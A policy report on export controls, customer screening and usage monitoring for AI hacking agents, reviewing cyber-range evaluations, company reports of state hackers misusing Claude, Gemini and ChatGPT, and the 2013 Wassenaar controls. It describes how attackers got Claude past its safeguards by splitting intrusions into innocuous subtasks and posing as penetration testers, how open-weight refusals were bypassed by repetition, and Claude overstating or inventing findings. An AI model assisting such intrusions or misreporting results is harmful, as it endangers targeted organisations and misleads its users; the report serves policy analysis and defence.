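# Customer Screening, Usage Monitoring and Export Controls for AI Hacking Tools

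## What are AI hacking agents, and where could a rule reach them?

An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can plan and carry out steps of a computer intrusion with little human direction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce only text. A model can attempt an attack, rather than just describe one, once a developer connects it to a program that runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results.

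Security firms use such agents to test their clients' defences, and criminals and government hackers use them to break in. Three kinds of rule might limit the hostile use. Customer screening, or KYC (from the banking phrase "know your customer"), means that a company selling access to a model checks who its customers are and who owns or directs them. Usage monitoring means that the company reviews what customers do with the model and cuts off those who misuse it. Export control means that a government requires a licence before anyone supplies certain things to foreigners. How much any of these achieves depends on how the agents work, who holds each part of them, and who is using them.

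### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions begin with reconnaissance. The attacker finds out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and which employees might open a malicious email. An agent does this by running scanning programs, reading their output and comparing the software versions with published lists of flaws. The work is dull and there is a lot of it, so automation helps a great deal.

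The next step is entry, through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in an exposed service. If the flaw is already public, an agent can write or adapt an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The agent can also search for flaws that are not yet public. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, the model found and exploited several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. One, in a widely used open-source database, let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it.

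The first machine an attacker reaches rarely holds anything worth stealing, so the attacker collects the passwords and keys stored there, uses them to log in to other machines, and works up to an administrator's account. Each step in this long sequence depends on what the last one turned up, and earlier AI models tended to stall partway through.

The final stage is to find the valuable data and copy it out unnoticed. An agent can sort through thousands of documents in several languages and pick out the few that matter, which once took a team of analysts. Staying unnoticed is harder for agents, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, against 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it improved on nearly everything else.

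None of these stages is new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The agency is concerned that agents make attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent.

### How far agents get on simulated networks

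The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluates agents on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks built for practice attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time.

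The models started on a computer with standard hacking programs and a network connection, but no passwords. Their only instruction was to recover the administrator's password hash for the fictional company's research division. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on many Windows networks an attacker can log in with the hash itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

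The test conditions limit what this result shows about attacks on other networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it ran automated protection software but had no security team watching it. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their traffic as internal and skip breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore strong evidence about movement through a network but weaker evidence about entry. Irregular's zero-days are more informative about entry.

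The rate of change is easier to see on an older AISI range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text by which providers measure use). GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator, so an attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill by spending more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by spring 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finishing all 32 steps in six out of ten attempts.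 Zero Energy was also completed before the end of the year.

It is less clear how well agents do against properly defended real systems. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies that rating to a model that can, without a person guiding it, either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Irregular, which tested the same model for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but none in the top difficulty band, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, as it probably does, in which case an ordinary company has more reason to worry than a well-run defence ministry.

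### The parts of an agent, and which rules touch them

A hacking agent has five parts, and different people may control each of them.

The model writes the commands. If it runs on a company's servers, the company can refuse customers, review their requests, and block dangerous requests with a classifier, a separate model that labels requests as allowed or not. Export controls may also apply to the model, but it is disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. That dispute is behind the US order of June 2026 that cut off access to two Claude models.

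The software that directs the model passes it the goal, runs its commands, returns the output and tracks what it has tried. The NCSC calls such programs "agentic offensive frameworks". Most began as tools for red teaming, in which hired testers attack a client's network to find its weak points, and the most prominent is currently Artex. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export lists, agreed export rules on "intrusion software" that were aimed at broadly this kind of program. But export rules generally don't cover software that its makers have published for anyone to download, and a single public release is enough for a framework to spread everywhere.

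Agents also use ordinary hacking programs, such as network scanners, password crackers and remote-control tools, which defenders use every day. According to the NCSC, the ones agents use give a typical attacker nothing he could not already get. Controlling these programs would do a lot of damage to security work for very little benefit.

A rule could also reach hacking agents through the computing power they run on. A company-run model runs in the company's data centre, but anyone running their own copy has to buy or rent computing power, and US controls on selling advanced chips to China affect that. The controls mainly affect training new models, though, because running an existing one is so cheap that no chip rule will make it unaffordable for a government. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on one of its ranges would cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and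 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Finally, people choose the target, pay the bills and read the results. Criminal charges and financial sanctions apply to them whatever model they use.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The most important fact about the model is where it runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet without holding a copy. An open-weight model has public weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it.

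The provider of a hosted model can ban accounts, tighten a filter after someone gets around it, or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights, because people can run copies on private machines that nobody else sees. A published model may still refuse harmful requests if it was trained to, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals simply by repeating the request a few times.

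Open-weight models are weaker than closed ones, and the size of the gap matters to rule-makers. AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The next open contender was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the weights in late July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it jointly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the range once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20.

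An open model could already take over a small, badly defended network some of the time, but it was far behind the best models at writing exploits. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. AISI cautioned that its figure does not predict whether open models will match the large gains closed models made in the spring.

Some cases fall between the two. The NCSC found attackers buying hosted access from illegal resellers. The provider still sees every request, but the account is in the reseller's name.

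### Who the state user is

"State hackers" covers at least three arrangements, and the rules affect them quite differently.

Some hackers work directly for a government agency. In 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with breaking into the Democratic Party's computers. Such officers have salaries, secure premises and little need for a foreign bank account, and they will not open an AI subscription under their employer's name.

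Others are contractors. In March 2025 the US charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, along with two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors alleged that the firm charged security agencies about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A contractor has a registered name, owners, suppliers and perhaps other clients that a screening check or sanctions order can use, though it can also set up a new company.

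Some attackers are criminals whom a government tolerates or hires. In 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB security service and two criminal hackers over the theft of data on some 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers was already on the FBI's most-wanted list for cybercrime, and according to the indictment he used his access to make money on the side. Such criminals are used to stolen cards and false identities, so checking a customer's name does little against them, though their behaviour may still reveal them.

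### How export law and sanctions work

Under American export law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a control list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, with a technical description of each. An exporter looks up the item and the destination country. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

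Most items are not on the list, so other rules depend on the buyer and the intended use. End-use controls require a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knows they are meant for a use such as a missile programme. End-user controls also require one for particular recipients. The best known is the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals who may not be sent US items without a licence, which BIS often refuses.

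Two other legal tools matter for AI. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California counts as exporting them to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. An is-informed letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for stated transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they often come before a public rule. The letters are quick, but the government does not publish them, so other companies cannot learn from them what the law now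 requires.

All of this assumes that something moves from one place to another. The weights of a hosted model stay where they are, and Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, but the technology itself does not. Open weights do cross borders, but once they are public there is no particular shipment to license.

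The Treasury can also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze whatever a named person or company owns within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with them, whatever the product. Selling a blocked company a subscription to a hosted model would ordinarily be illegal, whether or not a subscription counts as an export. Foreign banks tend to avoid blocked parties too, since they need access to dollars. The main weakness of these sanctions is that the Treasury has to know whom to name.

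### Five things a control might achieve

To say that a rule "works" against a state could mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A control might deny the state the capability entirely. This is the most demanding standard, since one open model, one reseller or one capable domestic laboratory is enough to defeat the control.

A rule might delay the capability by roughly the gap between closed and open models, which was four to seven months on AISI's mid-2026 figures. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their systems.

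A rule might raise the cost of hacking, which Reddie thinks is the realistic aim because no safeguard will be perfect. But a solved run of Zero Energy cost only $168 in computing, and i-Soon allegedly charged at least sixty times that for a single inbox. Adding a few thousand dollars to an operation might deter a petty criminal but would barely affect an intelligence service.

A rule might let outsiders learn that a hacking operation is under way. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can have a record of every command the agent wrote. But when it runs on an open model in a government building, the only traces are the ones it leaves on the victim's machines.

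A provider's information might also help attribute an operation to a particular government. A provider can detect an intrusion in progress without knowing who is behind it, for example when the account uses a false name and a stolen card. Payment records, working hours and choice of targets can narrow the list of suspects.

These aims can work against each other. Banning a state's hackers from a hosted model may deprive them of some capability for a few months, but it also prevents the provider from monitoring them. Controls also slow defenders. A hospital's security team that must wait for approval to test its own network with the best model loses time, while an attacker using an open model faces no such delay.

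## What have state hackers done with commercial AI models?

Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell AI models. Their investigators look for misuse, close the accounts they find and publish some of the cases. Anthropic has published the most detailed ones. The state hackers in these reports work mainly for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The companies differ somewhat on how much of the hacking AI now does.

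### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002, judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state, and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number and named no victims.

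The attackers built a control program around Claude. When an operator entered a target, the program divided the job into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked innocent by itself, and the copy doing it could not see the rest of the attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping to test a client's defences.

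Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, where it extracted password hashes, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, while the person spent five to twenty minutes.

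Humans made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in and the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. Anthropic also found signs that they handed their access to other teams after collecting what they wanted.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check all its results, and Anthropic regards this unreliability as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

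### Objections to the GTG-1002 report

Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic had told the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which helps the victims, but without published indicators outsiders could not confirm the intrusions or connect them to a known Chinese group. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases, but not for GTG-1002.

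Sceptics also doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and Anthropic did not explain what counts as a unit of tactical work. At its peak the group sent several requests a second, which is too fast for a person typing but could equally come from a script running in a loop. Anthropic gave stronger evidence of autonomy when it reported that Claude worked out for itself which stolen passwords opened which systems.

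On The Last Ones, one of AISI's later tests, a Claude model released five months after the operation still completed less than a third of the steps on a fixed budget. AISI's results suggest that a 2025 model probably could not have run a long intrusion from start to finish, but could have done many of the pieces with a control program to keep track of them and a person to approve each stage. This is roughly how Anthropic described the operation.

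The last complaint was that the attack contained nothing new. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, widely used programs such as network scanners and password crackers, so existing defences ought to have caught much of it. Anthropic agrees about the tools but concludes that hacking ability now comes more from coordinating common programs than from inventing new ones. The two views are compatible. A well-defended company had little new to fear from GTG-1002, but the group could attack 30 organisations with much less labour than before. An export rule on specialised hacking software would not have stopped it.

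### Russian espionage in Ukraine and Europe

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers Anthropic's next large set of cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. The most serious state case is GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator was a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz".

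Ukraine was the main target. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior officials. It also sought drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

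The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and changed their settings to send guests' traffic to its own servers. Those servers hosted fake prompts meant to get guests to install malware on their phones and laptops. The group then combined data from those devices with the hotels' guest records to identify people connected to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers.

Outside Europe, it broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. To get into email accounts, it mainly used device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine sign-in page and unknowingly gives the attacker's device access to the account. It copied mail from at least eight organisations this way, including a national prosecutor's office.

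GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Claude helped build target lists, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' machines and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person still made each targeting decision, so the operation was less autonomous than those of some criminal groups in the same report.

Anthropic was most worried by how GTG-20006 handled its own malware. Defenders usually slow attackers down by finding their tools and teaching security products to recognise them, which forces the attackers to write new ones. GTG-20006 had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rewrote and retested it until none did. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could, "at least in theory", now get round detections faster than defenders can produce them.

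### The students in Hunan

GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

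The group's research into new flaws was more unusual. The operators set up Claude to reverse-engineer the software of security products and network appliances, guess where the weaknesses were, write exploits, and test them on copies in a laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Agents kept searching while the operators were away. In a separate workflow, the group tried exploits on the same kinds of appliance at government organisations in several countries. Another thirteen agents collected public material, such as US military contract notices, on a schedule, and another program turned it into something like intelligence reports.

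It is unclear whether this was a state operation. Anthropic calls it espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that any agency ordered it. It also found that the operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. They might have been contractors, or students building a portfolio to sell to contractors. The answer matters for customer screening, because two undergraduates are on no sanctions list and have no obvious tie to the state.

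### Surveillance builders

Anthropic's September report also covers governments and contractors who used Claude for surveillance. Much of the work was ordinary programming, translation and clerical work. One consultant for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a system to intercept communications on all of the country's mobile networks. Iranian operators used it to build a malicious Firefox extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. Two Iranian units that shared no staff or code each used Claude for help with the same state system for managing surveillance cases.

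Several cases come from China. The users of one group of accounts compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, noting anything that could be used as leverage. One user said he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic said the work had once taken many teams of analysts, but a single office using an AI assistant was now producing thousands of investigations a month.

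Another operation tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters who had joined Syria's new army. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote his messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. In the role of an expert, it also checked that the deception was convincing. Claude refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

The clearest commercial case involved S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Anthropic says the company, or someone acting for it, used Claude to build a platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and loyalty to the government. The platform's briefings were in formal Arabic and looked like government documents. Anthropic closed the account in June 2026, when the platform was still a pilot. A leaked S2T brochure that the journalism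 network Forbidden Stories wrote about in 2023 described very similar abilities.

Very little of this is hacking in the narrow sense, and a filter that looks for exploit code would miss most of it. But it may help hackers choose their next targets. In the S2T brochure, the fake accounts were meant to join private chat groups, collect members' names and then send them phishing messages.

### No hacking case on the strongest models

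Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its strongest class of model. Every hacking case in its report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse of the strongest class in the report was a case of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

Anthropic credits the safeguards on these models. They are probably part of the explanation, but the weaker models were also good enough for what the hackers wanted, and the report would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. There is some separate evidence that hackers wanted stronger models and could not get them. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It stole other customers' access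 keys but failed to reach the model.

So restrictions may well have kept the best models from hackers for a time, but events in the same period show that a competent group can do a lot of harm with the next-best models.

### Google's reports of 2026

Google runs the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after they are hacked, so its reports include attacks in which the hackers used someone else's AI.

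Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, notes that hackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, to look things up and fix problems. Some have gone further, including a suspected Chinese group that used two published hacking frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose which scanning tools to use, stored what they learned and checked possible flaws. Google mentions no successful break-in.

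The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes hackers developed with AI. The hackers were criminals who planned to use it in a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by warning the software's maker. Google does not think they used Gemini, but it inferred from the code that they used AI. The code had textbook formatting, unusually helpful comments and an invented severity score.

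In September Google published a second report, based on its own tracking, platform data and Mandiant's investigations. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) lists the state groups in that report. Together with the groups from May, they make up most of the state hackers named in Google's 2026 reporting.

| State | Group | What it used AI for | Source |
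|---|---|---|---|
| China | APT27 | Writing software that probably manages a relay network, which hides where an attack comes from | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| China | Basin Castle | Profiling targets, writing phishing messages and malware, fixing commands after a break-in | SecurityWeek |
| China | Ravine Castle (APT24) | Intelligence gathering, attack tools and propaganda | SecurityWeek |
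| North Korea | APT45 | Thousands of repetitive prompts analysing known flaws and checking exploits | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| North Korea | Midnight Neptune (UNC1069) | Several stages of cryptocurrency theft | SecurityWeek |
| Iran | Calanque Ion (APT42) | Finding email addresses, researching people, translating phishing messages | SecurityWeek |
| Russia | Unnamed groups | Filler code that disguised malware sent to Ukrainian organisations | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

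In most of these cases, AI assisted human hackers. According to CyberInsider, one Chinese espionage group tried to build an agent that could observe a target, reason about it and scan it, but never got past the building stage. Google had not seen anyone run a fully automatic system that both found zero-days and used them on real targets. In the fastest operation in the September report, one criminal used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and launch a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours.

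*Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) reports that Google changed its assessment in November, placing the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Attackers were running agents that continuously read software updates, worked out which flaw each update fixed, and built an attack for anyone who had not yet installed it. Google said no human took part in that process.

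This doesn't contradict the September finding, because an update shows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, which makes an agent's job much easier than finding a zero-day. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that the attackers were using unfixed flaws at greater speed and scale, but without groundbreaking methods. Mancini does not tie the update-reading agents to any government.

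### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has published less about state hacking in 2026. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local staff apparently had no idea whom they were working for. OpenAI's reports of June and August 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, were also about propaganda.

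OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, among others. They used the model to help with phishing messages and scripts. The accounts overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described, and the email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

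The later reports do not show that state hackers had given up on ChatGPT, because OpenAI may have missed hacking cases or not published them.

### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported that hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea misused Gemini during 2025, and the same four countries dominate the 2026 reports. The surveillance cases also involved other states, such as Mali.

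The big change was that hackers handed more of their work to AI. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were bolting AI "onto old playbooks" to move faster and were gaining no new offensive ability from its models. The next month Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware it had seen that used a language model while running, to write scripts and disguise its own code. In February 2026 Google still thought attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents. By September Anthropic had reported that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its latest set of cases, and that Russian spies, criminal gangs and a lone political activist all used much the same methods.

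Google's February assessment came three months after Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, which described a state group already running agents on real targets. Both companies could have been right about what they saw on their own services, since hackers who wanted an agent may have preferred Claude Code to Gemini at the time.

Free software also helped the method spread. GTG-1002 built its own control program in 2025, but by 2026 several of the groups Anthropic investigated were using public frameworks that do much the same job, such as PentAGI, or versions of them. Hultquist told reporters in September that one could now assume every attacker used AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

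The break-ins still depended on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched machines. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and Anthropic notes that some of the worst damage came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### What company reports cannot show

A company can report only the misuse it catches, so careful hackers are likely to be underrepresented, and there is no way to tell by how much. A rising number of cases may mean more hacking with AI, better detection, or a larger team of investigators. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical.

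Each company also sees mainly its own service. Anthropic's investigators can read what GTG-20006 asked Claude, but not what it may have asked other models. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), points out that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. None of the three companies can see how people use open-weight models they run privately. Stolen access keys also make activity harder to trace, because it appears under the name of the customer who lost the key.

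Each company makes its own judgement about who is misusing its models, usually from evidence it keeps private. Anthropic sometimes states its confidence, and it had only low confidence that the man recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. AI also makes attribution harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, but Anthropic says this no longer works because a lone amateur can now produce one. They can still look at language, working habits, infrastructure and choice of targets, but a careful group can fake some of these.

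A few cases have outside confirmation and deserve more weight. Microsoft described GTG-20006's hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. The S2T case matches the leaked brochure, and the Chinese hackers OpenAI reported match groups that other firms had been following. GTG-1002 has no comparable public confirmation.

The companies also have commercial reasons both to publicise misuse and to keep quiet about it. Anthropic used the GTG-1002 report to urge security teams to adopt AI, which it sells, and Google promoted its own AI defence product alongside its November warning. But companies don't like to announce that spies used their products to steal from a government, so the most embarrassing cases may never become public.

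None of the reports measures what the hackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic tries to judge this from speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. If GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, the group was stealing government email long before language models could help. AI surely saved the group labour, but whether the group also reached victims it would otherwise have missed is a guess.

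The reports also say little about what happened after the ban. Closing an account cuts off one source of AI, but it does not recover stolen mailboxes or take down the hackers' servers. Google's May report describes Android malware called PROMPTSPY, whose operators could remotely replace its Gemini access key if Google disabled the old one. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it published, but it does not say how many of the groups were operating again a month later with a new account or a different model.

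## What did the 2013 Wassenaar controls cover, and why did security researchers object?

The export rules that come closest to covering hacking agents date from December 2013. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to them after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it on their critics.

Several cases came to light in 2011 and 2012. In 2011 protesters who got into the offices of Egypt's state security service found a sales offer for FinFisher, spyware made by the British-German company Gamma. Reporters in Tripoli learned that the French company Amesys had equipped Gaddafi's government to monitor Libya's internet traffic. In 2012 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found FinFisher in emails sent to Bahraini activists. It also linked software from the Italian firm Hacking Team to attacks on Moroccan journalists and on a human rights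 activist in the United Arab Emirates.

Export law barely applied to these sales. In 2012 Britain decided that Gamma needed a licence to sell FinFisher outside the EU, but only because the product used a kind of encryption already on the control list. Privacy International, a London campaign group, had threatened to take the government to court over FinFisher. Britain then proposed a Wassenaar control on spyware like FinFisher, France proposed one on monitoring systems like Amesys's, and the members adopted both.

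The French entry is narrow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), it covers systems that tap the internet backbone of a country or large region, search the traffic for information about individuals and map their relationships. It attracted few complaints, and most of the objections were to the British entry.

### What counts as intrusion software

The British entry depends on the term "intrusion software", which covers only programs that meet two criteria. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, the 2015 American proposal to adopt the controls, contains the full wording.

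One test in the definition is whether a program was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", the defences that stop a computer from running hostile code. The definition gives three examples of countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored in memory set aside for data. Address space layout randomisation shuffles where programs sit in memory, so that an attacker can't predict their locations. Sandboxing confines a program to a closed-off area.

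To meet the other test, which concerns effect, the program must either take or change data on the device, or divert a running program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. Copying a phone's messages meets the first condition, and a typical exploit meets the second. The device can be any computer or anything else that connects to a network, even a smart meter.

Many harmless programs have similar effects, so the definition relies mainly on the evasion test to exclude them. The drafters also explicitly excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track lost devices.

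### What needed a licence

Intrusion software itself is not on the control list. The 2013 entries cover the things around it:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software for developing or producing those systems
- technology for developing intrusion software

In FinFisher's case, the program that built a new infected file for each target needed an export licence, as did the server from which a police officer controlled the infected machines, but the infected file on an activist's computer could be sent abroad without one. This distinction was sensible because victims and antivirus companies send malware samples abroad all the time, and requiring a licence for each sample would have helped only attackers. A spyware vendor, however, has to sell the control system to stay in business.

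The last item on the list, "technology", broke this pattern. In export law, the term means information needed to develop, produce or use something, and people can transfer it in conversation as well as in documents. A company could therefore send malware abroad without a licence, but might need one to explain how to write it. Much of security researchers' work involves explaining to each other how attacks work.

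### The American proposal of May 2015

The EU copied the new entries into its own law at the end of 2014 with little controversy. The US proposal, published in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015, was much stricter. A company would have needed a licence to send any of these items to any country except Canada, and almost the only exemption was for exports to the US government or on its behalf.

BIS said it would look favourably on applications to export to American companies' subsidiaries outside the countries that worried it most, to business partners in closely allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would judge other applications case by case, but would normally refuse any for products that contained or supported rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence deep in a machine) or zero-day exploits.

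Applicants would have had to describe what their product did and, if BIS asked, hand over the relevant source code. Many commercial testing products contained encryption and were exported under a licence exception for encryption products. They would have lost that exception, although BIS expected to compensate by issuing broad licences. BIS admitted in the notice that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked for comments.

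### The objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the complaints into three categories: the entries were too broad and described the wrong things, the licensing burden on legitimate work was heavy, and the control on technology could cripple research.

The rule would have made it easier to publish some software flaws than to report them to the companies that could fix them. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and, to persuade the company, writes an exploit and explains how it gets past the router's defences. She could have sent the exploit without a licence, but the explanation seemed to count as technology for developing intrusion software. BIS wrote in its notice that such technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers.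 She would have needed a licence to send the explanation to the manufacturer, but not to post it with the exploit on a public website, where attackers could read it, because export rules don't apply to published information.

Incident responders faced the same problem with less time. When an attack is spreading, teams at companies in several countries share samples and analysis within hours. BIS estimated that a license application would take 58 minutes to complete, but this excludes the wait for a decision.

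The presumption of refusal worried makers of testing tools. Commercial testing products generally let customers load their own exploits, which may well be zero-days. On a literal reading, nearly every serious product therefore "supports" zero-days.

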